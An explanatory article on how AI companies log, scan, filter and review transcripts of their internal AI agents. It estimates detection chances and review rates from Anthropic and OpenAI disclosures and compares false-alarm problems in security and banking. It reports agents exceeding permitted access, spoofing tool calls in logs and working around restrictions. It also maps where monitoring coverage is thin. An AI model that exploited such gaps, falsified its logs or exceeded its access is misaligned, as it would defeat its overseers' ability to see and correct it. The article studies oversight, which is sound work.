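# Audit budgets and the share of logged AI agent actions that people review

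## From a logged action to a human reader

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by acting on a computer. It runs commands, edits files, calls other software, and chooses each step based on the results so far. Companies that run agents keep a log of what each agent saw, wrote and did. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists the contents of logs as the instructions a model received, its replies and written-out reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and details such as timestamps and error codes. The full record of one agent run is called a transcript, or at some companies a trajectory. Agents produce far more transcripts than people could read, so AI companies have other AI models scan them and pass a small selection to people. The audit budget is the number or share of cases that those people have time to examine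 in a given period.

Logs matter for AI safety mainly because of scheming, the possibility that an AI covertly pursues goals its developers would reject. The argument from logging is that a scheming AI would be more exposed than human conspirators, who can meet in private, because it plans on computers its operator controls, and the operator can save every word. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares the two threats for an AI company that might face both. Spies have private lives, in which they can plan, use an unmonitored internet connection, and get help from a foreign state. The company can keep copies of an AI apart and control what information they receive. But Redwood Research notes that AIs would take many more actions in total, and a few catastrophic ones could go unnoticed among the rest.

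AI companies already rely on monitoring of this kind. In a risk assessment for one of its models, Anthropic lists internal monitoring among its current mitigations and says it hopes to improve the coverage. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Progress Report* (2026). In that study, METR concluded that the companies' own agents could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents work by themselves without anyone knowing, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so.

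But logging exposes a plot only if someone examines the right part of the record, recognizes that it is harmful, and does so in time to act. If no one reads the transcript, the plot is about as well hidden as if it had never been logged, though investigators can still use the transcript afterwards.

The EU's AI Act treats recording and oversight as separate duties. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that keeping a log does not fulfil the duty of oversight. Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives drew the same distinction in a letter to Anthropic, written after the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The office asked whether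 anyone collected network logs of the test environments and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them".

### One action, stage by stage

*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* divides monitoring into logging, analysing the logs, and following up on anything that looks concerning. A finer division helps in estimating the chance of catching a problem. In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to speed up a slow set of software tests. The agent does this, but also edits a script so that one security check no longer runs.

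The company must first have recorded the edit, which it won't have done if the agent ran on a system that stores nothing. A false record is as bad as a missing one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the internal OpenAI models that broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in 2026 learned to spoof their tool calls, so the commands and outputs in the transcripts no longer matched what the agents had done.

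Next, the transcript has to reach a monitor, an AI model or program that reads it and scores how suspicious it is. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a pilot assessment in which METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed all calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent launches for parts of a task.

If the score is high enough, the monitor raises a flag, a mark that the transcript may contain harmful behaviour. The edit to the script may not score high enough, because engineers often switch off checks for honest reasons and this change is among many others that the company asked for.

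Before people review flagged transcripts, further filters, often AI models themselves, summarise them and set most of them aside. These filters can discard a transcript that the monitor rightly flagged, as GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

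Someone then has to read the log, which takes longer than one might expect. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer the question and left a communication log of 7,230 words.

The reader must also be able to recognize an error. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. Its answer fell within the permitted tolerance. The researchers learned only by going through its steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The agent had taken a shortcut and showed no sign of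 plotting, but spotting the error still required people who knew how the calculation should be done.

Readers can also dismiss a correct flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this in a related process, the vetting of the environments in which its models train. Human reviewers mistook some of the monitors' flags for false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

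Detection is complete once a reader recognizes the problem. To prevent the harm, someone with authority must still stop the agent, restore the security check and find out what got through while it was off.

### Multiplying the stages

Each stage can happen only if the one before it did. The chance of detecting a harmful action is therefore a product of conditional probabilities, where the upright bar means "given":

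P(detection) = P(recorded) × P(scanned | recorded) × P(flagged | scanned) × P(read | flagged) × P(recognised | read)

"Read" covers two hurdles here, the later filters and the reviewers' limited time. The figures in this example are invented:

| Stage | Chance, given the stage before | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The company records the action | 0.95 | 95% |
| A monitor scans the transcript | 0.5 | 47.5% |
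| The monitor flags it | 0.8 | 38% |
| It passes the filters and a person reads it | 0.5 | 19% |
| The reader recognises the harm | 0.7 | 13.3% |

A harmful action has only about a 13% chance of detection, even though no single stage looks hopeless and the monitor is fairly good. If staff act in time in half the cases they recognise, they prevent fewer than 7% of harmful actions.

The product of the stages' rates can't exceed the lowest of them. With half of the recorded transcripts unscanned, detection would reach only 50% even if every other stage were perfect. Raising the monitor's true-positive rate (the share of harmful cases that it flags) from 0.8 to 1 would add only about three percentage points to overall detection, whereas scanning every recorded transcript would double the overall rate to about 27%. Even five stages that each work 90% of the time give only 59% together, and each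 would have to work about 98% of the time to reach 90% overall.

The formula doesn't assume that the stages are independent, but each factor must describe harmful actions that reached that stage. A figure for average activity can mislead, because a monitor may scan nearly everything while the harmful action falls in the small share it doesn't scan. Something like this happened in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI puts the share of traffic outside its monitoring below 0.1%, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the company's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written-out reasoning, did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations involved. A scheming agent would have a strong reason to look for such gaps in monitoring.

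A plot usually takes more than one action, which helps the defender. If ten harmful actions each had an independent 13% chance of detection, the company would detect at least one about 76% of the time. Shared failures reduce that benefit. If all ten belong to the same kind of run, and the company either records and scans them all or misses them all, the chance of detecting at least one falls to about 46%. Further actions could not raise it above 47.5%, which is the chance that the company records and scans that kind of run.

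When harmful actions are unlikely to be detected, a shortage of known cases is also weak evidence of safety. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) discussed "AI insiders", systems that betray the trust and access an organisation has given them. They thought it unsurprising that few cases had come to light, since no one was actively searching for them. Even with the amount of searching in the worked example, there is about a one in four chance that ten independent harmful actions would all go unnoticed.

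### Coverage, review rate and the chance of detection

Coverage is the share of agent activity that a monitor scans. The review rate is the share that a person reads, and it is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of actions, transcripts or flags. People often mistake either figure for the chance of detection, which is a different quantity.

Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts in a week. The monitor scans 990,000 of them and flags 1,000, and staff have time to read 50, which is the weekly audit budget. Coverage is 99%, and the review rate is 0.005% of transcripts or 5% of flags. Suppose also that ten of the million transcripts contain something harmful, and that staff recognise harm in 70% of the harmful transcripts they read. If the monitor flags all ten and ranks them at the top, staff read them all and catch about seven. If the agents disguise their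 work well enough for the monitor to score all ten as routine, staff catch none, even though coverage and the review rate are the same.

If the staff instead picked their 50 transcripts at random from the million, they would open a harmful one about once in 2,000 weeks. Whether they see harmful transcripts therefore depends almost entirely on how well the monitor selects what they read. A tiny review rate means that people are relying on the monitor, but it does not by itself prove that oversight has failed. This reliance grows with the volume of work. If agents produce twice as many transcripts and the staff stays the same size, the review rate halves, while coverage can remain at 99%.

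To estimate the chance of detection, an outsider would need figures for each stage. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends that companies publish roughly these figures. It asks for the fraction of model outputs monitored in each type of deployment, the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the fraction of those that reviewers escalate. (A synthetic attack is a transcript that testers construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned AI might do.) The product of these three fractions would approximate the formula above for attacks that resemble the synthetic ones. GovAI finds that current disclosures fall short. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks get through the later filters. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything its employees had independently flagged, but this is weak evidence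 that the monitor catches subtle cases if employees notice only the obvious ones.

### Offline monitoring and blocking

The chain described so far is offline monitoring, in which the monitor examines an action after the agent has carried it out, so it can detect harm but cannot block it. The alternative is a program that inspects each action before it takes effect. Anthropic built one for its testing environments after the unauthorised access of 2026. When a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape it, or unexpectedly obtains internet access, a classifier blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Until then the company had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

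A monitor that blocks actions doesn't have to wait for a person to review them. With the figures in the table, a monitor that blocked everything it flagged would stop 38% of harmful actions, while a person would eventually recognise 13%. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of blocking. A blocking monitor has to decide quickly, without seeing what the agent does next, and each of its mistakes halts legitimate work, so developers have reason to make it less sensitive. A person could watch the agent in real time instead, but Passi and Singh judge this harder than auditing afterwards, because the person faces the same amount of detail while the agent's plan keeps changing.

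The line between the two arrangements is partly a matter of speed. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, notes in its report on OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents that shorter delays could eventually allow checks before an action instead of after it. Until then, much depends on the time to detection, which is the delay between a harmful action and someone recognising it. GovAI also wants companies to report this figure. A disabled security check may do no damage until somebody exploits it, so a reviewer who finds the edit the next morning may well be early enough. But an agent that copies a secret file to an outside server finishes within minutes. Any estimate of the chance of detection therefore needs to specify a deadline. If an agent completes its harm in an hour, a weekly review has almost no chance of detecting it in time.

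## How much AI companies log, scan and read

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published figures for some of the steps in logging, scanning and reading agent actions. The figures cover agents that work inside the companies, mostly on code. They count different things over different periods, so a figure from either company is hard to interpret without its date and denominator. GovAI knows of no other company that has published information about its offline monitoring.

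Anthropic has disclosed more in a series of documents. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent. An April risk update has separate sections on testing the monitors and on monitoring during training. The second Risk Report, published on 14 August, covers events up to 15 July. Anthropic bases its risk estimates partly on this monitoring. In February it wrote that sabotage with severe consequences would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight. The likelihood would then depend on how often the models had dangerous goals and how much the company monitored them.

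### What Anthropic logs and scans

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an article on a security blog, tabulates the August monitoring figures, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the passage behind them in condensed form.

Anthropic logs more than it scans. It excludes some forms of non-coding use from offline monitoring but logs most of that traffic, so investigators could still review it later. The logs also have gaps. In one case, an employee's AI use had not been logged when one of the employee's agents deleted many computing jobs, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic's plans for more capable models include an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would gather logs of all critical AI development work in one place and have AI analyse them. According to thezvi, the company isn't close to completing those plans.

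A company can also keep transcripts without flagging the suspicious ones. For nearly a year, until April 2026, Anthropic ran its contractors' conversations with Claude without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. The setting that turned off the blocking also stopped the system from recording flags. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that nobody could then find the suspicious conversations without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message that people had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 62 had not come from deliberate testing, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in those 62. These transcripts recorded people chatting with a model, not agents at work, but a company that keeps its agents' transcripts can also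 scan all of them later. A later scan can't prevent harm that has already happened, but it can reveal it.

Anthropic runs two monitors for day-to-day scanning of internal traffic. One, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reads only what the model wrote. The other, based on Claude Opus 4.8, also reads the prompt, which is the input the model was given. How much they scan depends on the type of traffic. In the table, an agent scaffold is the software that carries out a model's tool calls and returns the results. Extended thinking is reasoning that a model writes before it replies.

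| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended thinking, from the most common agent scaffolds | Output only | All |
| Other replies with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a real impact, from the most common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
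| Any traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

These rates apply to most internal users, not all of them. The prompt-and-output monitor also reads everything that the output-only monitor flags.

A rate of 25% doesn't mean that three quarters of the agents' work escapes the fuller monitor. Anthropic samples individual prompts and replies, and a single run can contain a great many. If a run includes four potentially harmful tool calls and the monitor picks each with an independent 25% chance, it will pick at least one of them 68% of the time. A prompt from late in a run usually also contains the earlier steps, because the scaffold has to show the model what it has already done. This probably explains why, as rud.is reports, roughly half of the tokens from agent scaffolds reach the fuller monitor at some point. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.)

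At the lower rates, repetition helps less. If a run makes 100 requests in the 0.2% category, the monitor has about an 18% chance of reading at least one of them. At 0.02%, the chance falls to about 2%. According to rud.is, the 0.2% category contained all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

The table also doesn't give one coverage figure for the whole company, because Anthropic doesn't report its total volume of transcripts. The fuller monitor would sample about 20% of tool-using traffic if four fifths of that traffic fell into the 25% category and the rest into the 0.2% category, but only about 5% if the proportions were reversed.

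On 31 August Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agentic use of its frontier models. It gave no sampling rates for the added traffic, so the share monitored could be anything from a fraction of a per cent to all of it. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### From flag to reader at Anthropic

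Anthropic's monitors look for serious deception of users, deliberate sabotage of a task, attempts to weaken security or make agents harder to observe, and anything that could contribute to one of the eight routes to catastrophe the company tracks. A second stage removes common kinds of false alarm. A tool then summarises what is left and picks out the most concerning actions for the company's researchers, who read about 50 transcripts a week and escalate some of them.

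Thezvi reads Anthropic's tests as showing that the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but also lost many of the harmful cases the first stage had caught, and in two of the tests it lost most of them. He is fairly relaxed about this if the losses are random, because enough cases would still get through to reveal a problem. He would worry much more if the losses followed a pattern.

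This filter doesn't account for the whole drop from flags to readings. Nearly all of the roughly 100,000 weekly flags are presumably false alarms, so dividing by 185 leaves about 540. The summarising tool and the limits on people's time would have to cut that number by a further factor of about 11 to reach 50. The calculation is rough, since the filter may perform differently on real traffic than in tests, but it suggests that a good deal of selection happens in the steps Anthropic has tested least. The company says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and the human review.

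A staff member from METR, an outside organization, spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several weaknesses that were new to the company. Anthropic has fixed some of them. The new weaknesses were all less severe than the ones it already knew about, which it describes only in the unredacted version of its August report to keep the details out of search indexes and training data.

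Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days early in a model's deployment. That may be quick enough for harm that takes months to build up, such as a slow distortion of safety research, but not for the theft of a file.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI reported in *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment* (March 2026) that its monitor had scanned tens of millions of transcripts from its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 transcripts triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. The monitor found agents that worked around restrictions or tried to upload files to the public internet, but OpenAI said it had found no real cases of sabotage or scheming.

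OpenAI scans nearly all of its internal coding traffic, whereas Anthropic samples. OpenAI reports that less than 0.1% of this coding traffic goes unmonitored, but that figure does not cover its models' other traffic. Pistillo and colleagues point out that when OpenAI describes its monitoring more broadly, it claims to cover only "most" of the settings in which it deploys frontier models.

The companies also use different kinds of models as monitors. OpenAI chose GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time, and gave it the whole conversation, including the agent's tool calls and written-out reasoning. Anthropic's monitors are older than the most capable agents they monitor, which by August included Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model. A stronger monitor can follow more complicated work, but if a model were scheming, a second copy used as its monitor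 might deliberately fail to report it. An OpenAI researcher has acknowledged this problem and said that the company runs several monitors over each transcript, including older models.

OpenAI's monitoring is also faster. The monitor reportedly scans a conversation within 30 minutes of its end. In one incident disclosed in September 2026, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reading the transcript three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours. This incident may not be typical, but it shows that a company can scan almost everything quickly and still take hours to stop an agent after a person starts reading.

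### What share people read

Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research used these disclosures to estimate how much agent activity people review. For OpenAI, they estimate 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding transcripts. The estimate is a range because "tens of millions" is imprecise, and 1,000 alerts are 0.01% of 10 million transcripts but 0.001% of 100 million.

Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of agent transcripts, but the total has been estimated from the number flagged. The company's monitors flag one to two transcripts in every thousand. If that comes to roughly 100,000 flags a week, the agents must produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. The 50 that people read each week would then be one in every one to two million.

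| Company and period | Cases that reach people | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, five months, reported in March 2026 | About 1,000 alerts | 10 to 100 million transcripts | 0.001% to 0.01% |
| Anthropic, one week in mid-2026 | About 50 readings | 50 to 100 million transcripts | 0.00005% to 0.0001% |
| Anthropic, one week in mid-2026 | About 50 readings | About 100,000 flags | 0.05% |

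The same 50 readings are 0.0001% of transcripts or 0.05% of flags, a difference of at least 500 times. They would be about 9% of the roughly 540 flags that may survive the second-stage filter. A critic of the company could cite 0.0001% and a defender 9% for the same work by the same few researchers. The share of transcripts reflects how much people rely on the monitors, and the share of flags reflects how much they rely on the filters that sort the flags.

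The Anthropic estimate also combines figures from two documents. The 50 readings come from the August Risk Report, which covers the period up to mid-July. The flag figures come from a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, which gives other figures for August. Between the two dates, Anthropic widened its monitoring, which could have raised the number of flags and may also have changed the number of readings. The traffic may also differ, because the flag figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, while the 50 readings come from a system that receives traffic from most internal users. If some of those 50 came from other platforms, the share for the main platform would be even lower.

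It is also unclear what counts as a transcript. According to the September post, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August, which would add up to about five million hours of work a week. Spread over 50 to 100 million transcripts, that is only three to six minutes each, which is short for the full run of a coding agent. The flag figures may count pieces of runs, brief subagent runs, or traffic from agents outside the 30,000. If each of the 50 transcripts that people read were a long run made up of 100 such pieces, they would have read 0.005% to 0.01% of the activity. That share is still tiny, but it is about 100 times the published estimate, so the estimate could be off by a couple of orders of magnitude. In their executive summary, Pistillo and colleagues say, more safely, that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity.

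OpenAI's 1,000 alerts over five months come to about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's 50. The percentages in the table differ almost entirely because Anthropic's agents produce, by these estimates, between 10 and 200 times as many transcripts a week as OpenAI's did. Some of that difference may be real growth, since OpenAI's figures are from the winter and Anthropic's from the summer of a year in which companies handed much more work to agents. Different ways of counting a transcript probably account for part of it too. The weekly counts aren't exactly comparable either, because OpenAI's covers alerts, many of them from tests, while Anthropic's covers transcripts that someone read. The table therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI's staff read a larger part of the record than Anthropic's.

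All these estimates count only what reaches dedicated safety reviewers, not what the people who use the agents see. An engineer who asks an agent for code sees at least the result, and Anthropic lists informal monitoring during ordinary use among its safeguards. It is hard to say how much this informal monitoring adds. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the company warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. An employee who skims the finished work may also never see the steps that led to it.

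### What the published figures leave out

GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge from these disclosures how effective Anthropic's or OpenAI's offline monitoring is overall. The table compares the four figures GovAI wants companies to report with what the two companies have made public.

| Figure that GovAI recommends | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of model outputs monitored, by type of deployment | Sampling rates by type of traffic, but no total volume | More than 99.9% of internal coding traffic |
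| Share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Test results for the monitors and the second-stage filter, but no extensive tests of the summarising tool | A comparison with cases that employees had noticed |
| Share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | No extensive tests of human review | Reliability standards for reviewers still to come |
| Time from attack to detection | Human review almost always within a week | Automated scan within about 30 minutes |

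Anthropic's August report gives part of the figure GovAI found missing, since the losses at the second stage show how many attacks the filter discards. It doesn't give the full figure, because the summarising tool can still leave attacks that pass the filter out of what it shows people.

GovAI also recommends that the synthetic attacks resemble those a misaligned AI might attempt. Otherwise, good results on the second and third figures mean little. A monitor might flag 95% of crude attacks, in which an agent states its intentions in its reasoning, but only 20% of attacks that look like ordinary engineering. A company that tested mostly with crude attacks would report a figure near 95%. Outsiders couldn't spot the problem from the percentage alone, so the company would also have to describe how it made the attacks.

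Tests of the monitors have begun to use more realistic material. Apollo Research inserted failures of varying severity into real agent transcripts and measured how many the monitor missed. It tested two programs that vet agents' actions, Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's auto-review for its Codex agent. Pistillo and colleagues write that nobody has yet run or published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors pass on.

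One proposal is for a company to plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden weakness, across all of its agents' activity and report the share that neither monitors nor people found. This single miss rate would automatically include flaws in traffic that no monitor scans. GovAI's approach reports separate fractions instead, which would show at which stage attacks are missed and therefore what to repair.

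Other fields have required such tests for years. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays to measure how often they notice. US clinical laboratories must analyze samples whose correct results only the testers know, or face sanctions. People and AI models both behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, so Pistillo and colleagues expect the results to overstate how much a company would detect in practice. Outsiders would still learn more from a test of the whole chain than they can work out today.

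They also want companies to report how long people take to review and fix a problem after an agent causes it. They would split this time into the delay before the problem is flagged, the delay before a person looks at the flag, and the delay before the company acts. They also want companies to track how the total changes under pressure. If one incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers kept reading 50 transcripts a week, the review would take nearly two years. Staff would surely speed up in an emergency, but no company has shown by how much.

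### Google, Meta and xAI

Much less is public about the other large developers, though they may still monitor their agents. Pistillo and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's *AI Control Roadmap*, published in June 2026, as one source for the claim that AI monitors now do most of the reviewing and pass possible problems to people. They don't use it to estimate Google's review rate.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says that Google DeepMind and Meta took part in METR's study of possible rogue deployments, so at least one outside organisation has looked at agents inside both companies. xAI was not among the four participants. According to thezvi, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has said that the company has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. That remark doesn't show whether anyone at xAI reads the agents' logs, or how many they read.

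## False alarms and the size of the audit budget

Anthropic's monitors flag about 2,000 transcripts for every one that its researchers read. Most of the flags are presumably false alarms, which can happen even with good monitors. When harmful transcripts are very rare, a monitor that correctly clears 99% of harmless ones will still raise far more false alarms than true ones.

Two rates describe how well a monitor performs. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Testers can measure both by running the monitor on transcripts they already know to be harmful or harmless. A reviewer who opens a flagged transcript needs to know how likely it is to be harmful. This is the monitor's precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Precision depends on both rates and on the base rate, which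 is the share of all cases that are harmful.

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts in a week and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.001%. A monitor with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 8 of the 10 harmful transcripts and about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Its precision would be 8 in 10,008, or 0.08%, so a reviewer would open about 1,250 flagged transcripts for each harmful one.

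Bayes' rule gives the same result for any set of rates. Write *b* for the base rate, *t* for the true-positive rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. A randomly chosen transcript is both harmful and flagged with probability *b* × *t*, and both harmless and flagged with probability (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is the first of these as a share of their sum:

P(harmful | flagged) = (*b* × *t*) / (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

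With the figures above, this is 0.000008 / (0.000008 + 0.0099999), or about 0.0008.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess a much higher chance because they forget the base rate.

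### Why the false-positive rate sets the workload

The number of flags is the number of transcripts multiplied by the formula's denominator. When harm is rare, the term for harmless transcripts makes up almost all of the denominator, so the number of flags to review is roughly the number of transcripts times the false-positive rate. The table shows how the example changes when one rate changes.

| Monitor | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision |
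|---|---|---|---|
| 80% true-positive, 1% false-positive | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| 100% true-positive, 1% false-positive | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 80% true-positive, 0.1% false-positive | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 80% true-positive, 0.001% false-positive | 8 | 10 | 44% |

A perfect true-positive rate would catch two more harmful transcripts, which may matter a great deal, but reviewers would still have about the same number of flagged transcripts to read. Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten would reduce that number almost tenfold.

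Axelsson reached this conclusion about software that detects break-ins to computers. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. For two thirds of its alarms to be genuine, the software would have to detect all 20 and wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. If it detected only 70% of the intruders' records, 58% of its alarms would still be genuine. But if it detected all of them and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% would be. He doubted that any detector could achieve a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions.

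He also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions. The same problem arises with AI agents. If a company's agents double their output and the number of harmful transcripts stays at 10, the monitor's false-positive rate has to halve to keep the number of flags the same.

Outsiders can use this arithmetic to estimate a monitor's false-positive rate from the share of transcripts it flags. Anthropic's monitors flag one to two transcripts in every thousand, so if harm is rare, their false-positive rate must be around 0.1% to 0.2%, or higher if they scanned only some of those transcripts. Outsiders can't estimate the true-positive rate this way, because catching harmful transcripts adds so few flags. In the example, a monitor that missed all 10 harmful transcripts would raise 10,000 flags instead of 10,008.

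The transcripts that a monitor doesn't flag are just as uninformative. In the example, 99.9998% of them are harmless, compared with 99.999% of all the transcripts, so the high figure is little evidence that the monitor works. Axelsson found that the harmless share of unflagged items stays close to 100% whatever the detection rate, so a company could report it truthfully about a useless monitor.

### Measured false alarms in computer security and banking

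Computer security teams have dealt with this problem for decades. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examines the security operations centre (the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks) at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. From December 2020 to July 2022, the centre's network monitoring tool raised 14.4 million alerts, about 25,000 a day. Only 0.01% of them came from successful attacks. An automatic system dealt with 45% of the alerts by blocking the addresses behind them, which left almost 14,000 a day for a team of nine.

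Even 0.01% overstates how useful the alerts were. Of the 1,114 alerts connected with successful attacks, 1,101 came from a single break-in, in which the intruder used a captured server to scan and attack other machines. The other two successful attacks in the period produced only 13 alerts. A company that counts alerts will therefore get a very different precision from one that counts incidents. Grouping the alerts from one machine into a single case can save reviewers a lot of work, but it can also lose details. The monitoring tool combined many scanning alerts into summaries that left out which machines the attacker had scanned, and investigators later had to recover this from other logs.

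Most of the alerts pointed to real events. Yang and colleagues attributed 27% to failed attacks and 49% to "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly recognised a suspicious event that had an acceptable explanation, such as a security scan the centre had ordered itself. They could not explain the other 24%. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 20 people who work in such centres and found that they commonly attributed most false alarms to benign triggers.

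AI agents probably set off many alarms of this kind. If an agent switches off a security check because an engineer asked it to, a monitor designed to detect disabled checks would flag the action, and better detection wouldn't change that. To avoid the false alarm, the monitor would need information on what the engineer had asked for and whether the engineer was allowed to ask.

A monitoring system can raise many false alarms and still miss real attacks. Between 2018 and 2022 the Illinois centre investigated 11 successful attacks, four of which its network alerts had failed to detect. Account owners reported two of the four, and the centre learned of the others from other people or tools. The alerts therefore had a true-positive rate of about 64%, but the sample is very small and leaves out any attack that nobody discovered.

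Sources disagree somewhat about how much harm false alarms do. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues, who argued that false positives had no significant effect on the security centres they considered. But according to Yang and colleagues, the 18 people interviewed for that study worried about the volume of unfiltered alerts. One possible explanation for the 2019 finding is that an experienced analyst can dismiss a familiar alert in seconds. The transcript of a long agent run takes much longer to read, so the same number of false alarms would take up more of an AI company's reviewing time.

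Banks have a similar problem with software that looks for money laundering. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) puts the share of false alerts across the industry at over 90%, while *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) cites over 98%. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks, found that 19 US banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and sent the authorities more than 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. That is one report for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, investigators followed up a median of 4% of the reports. These figures suggest that about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

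The bank lobby had an interest in showing that the rules waste effort, and a report can be useful even if no investigator calls the bank about it. According to the ABA Banking Journal, more than 87% of the cases that US tax investigators recommended for prosecution over two years had a related filing from a financial institution. Some of that overlap is inevitable when institutions file so many reports, but it shows that a record with low precision can still help once investigators have a suspect.

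### Adding a second filter

Suppose it takes 20 minutes to read a flagged transcript. The 10,008 flags in the example would then take more than 3,300 hours a week, enough to occupy 83 people full time. The company could instead run a second filter on the flagged transcripts only. Say that it keeps 70% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones:

| Stage | Harmful left | Harmless left | Precision | Share of all harmful cases left |
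|---|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% | 100% |
| After the monitor | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% | 80% |
| After the second filter | 5.6 | 50 | 10% | 56% |

About 56 cases remain, of which five or six are harmful, and one person could read them all in half a week. The two stages together have a false-positive rate of 0.005%, only five times Axelsson's target. But the share of harmful transcripts that reach a human reader falls from 80% to 56%, because the second stage discards two or three that the monitor had correctly flagged.

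The filter in this example removes about the same share of false alarms as Anthropic's second stage did in tests, but it keeps a larger share of the harmful cases than Anthropic's did in at least two of those tests.

Two stages also save computing power. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with the classifiers that check its models' outputs for policy violations. The company ran a light check on all traffic and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged, which cut the extra computing from 23% to about 1%.

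Anthropic has also used two stages to search stored transcripts. After its models attacked real systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed all of them. The scan found the four incidents the company already knew about, which took place in seven runs, and nothing else as serious. Those seven runs were less than one in a million of the flagged transcripts. Most of the other flags were not errors, because the first stage looked for internet access, not misconduct, but no human team could have read them all. It is encouraging that the scan found all four known incidents, but this doesn't show how well it would find a kind of incident that nobody had seen before.

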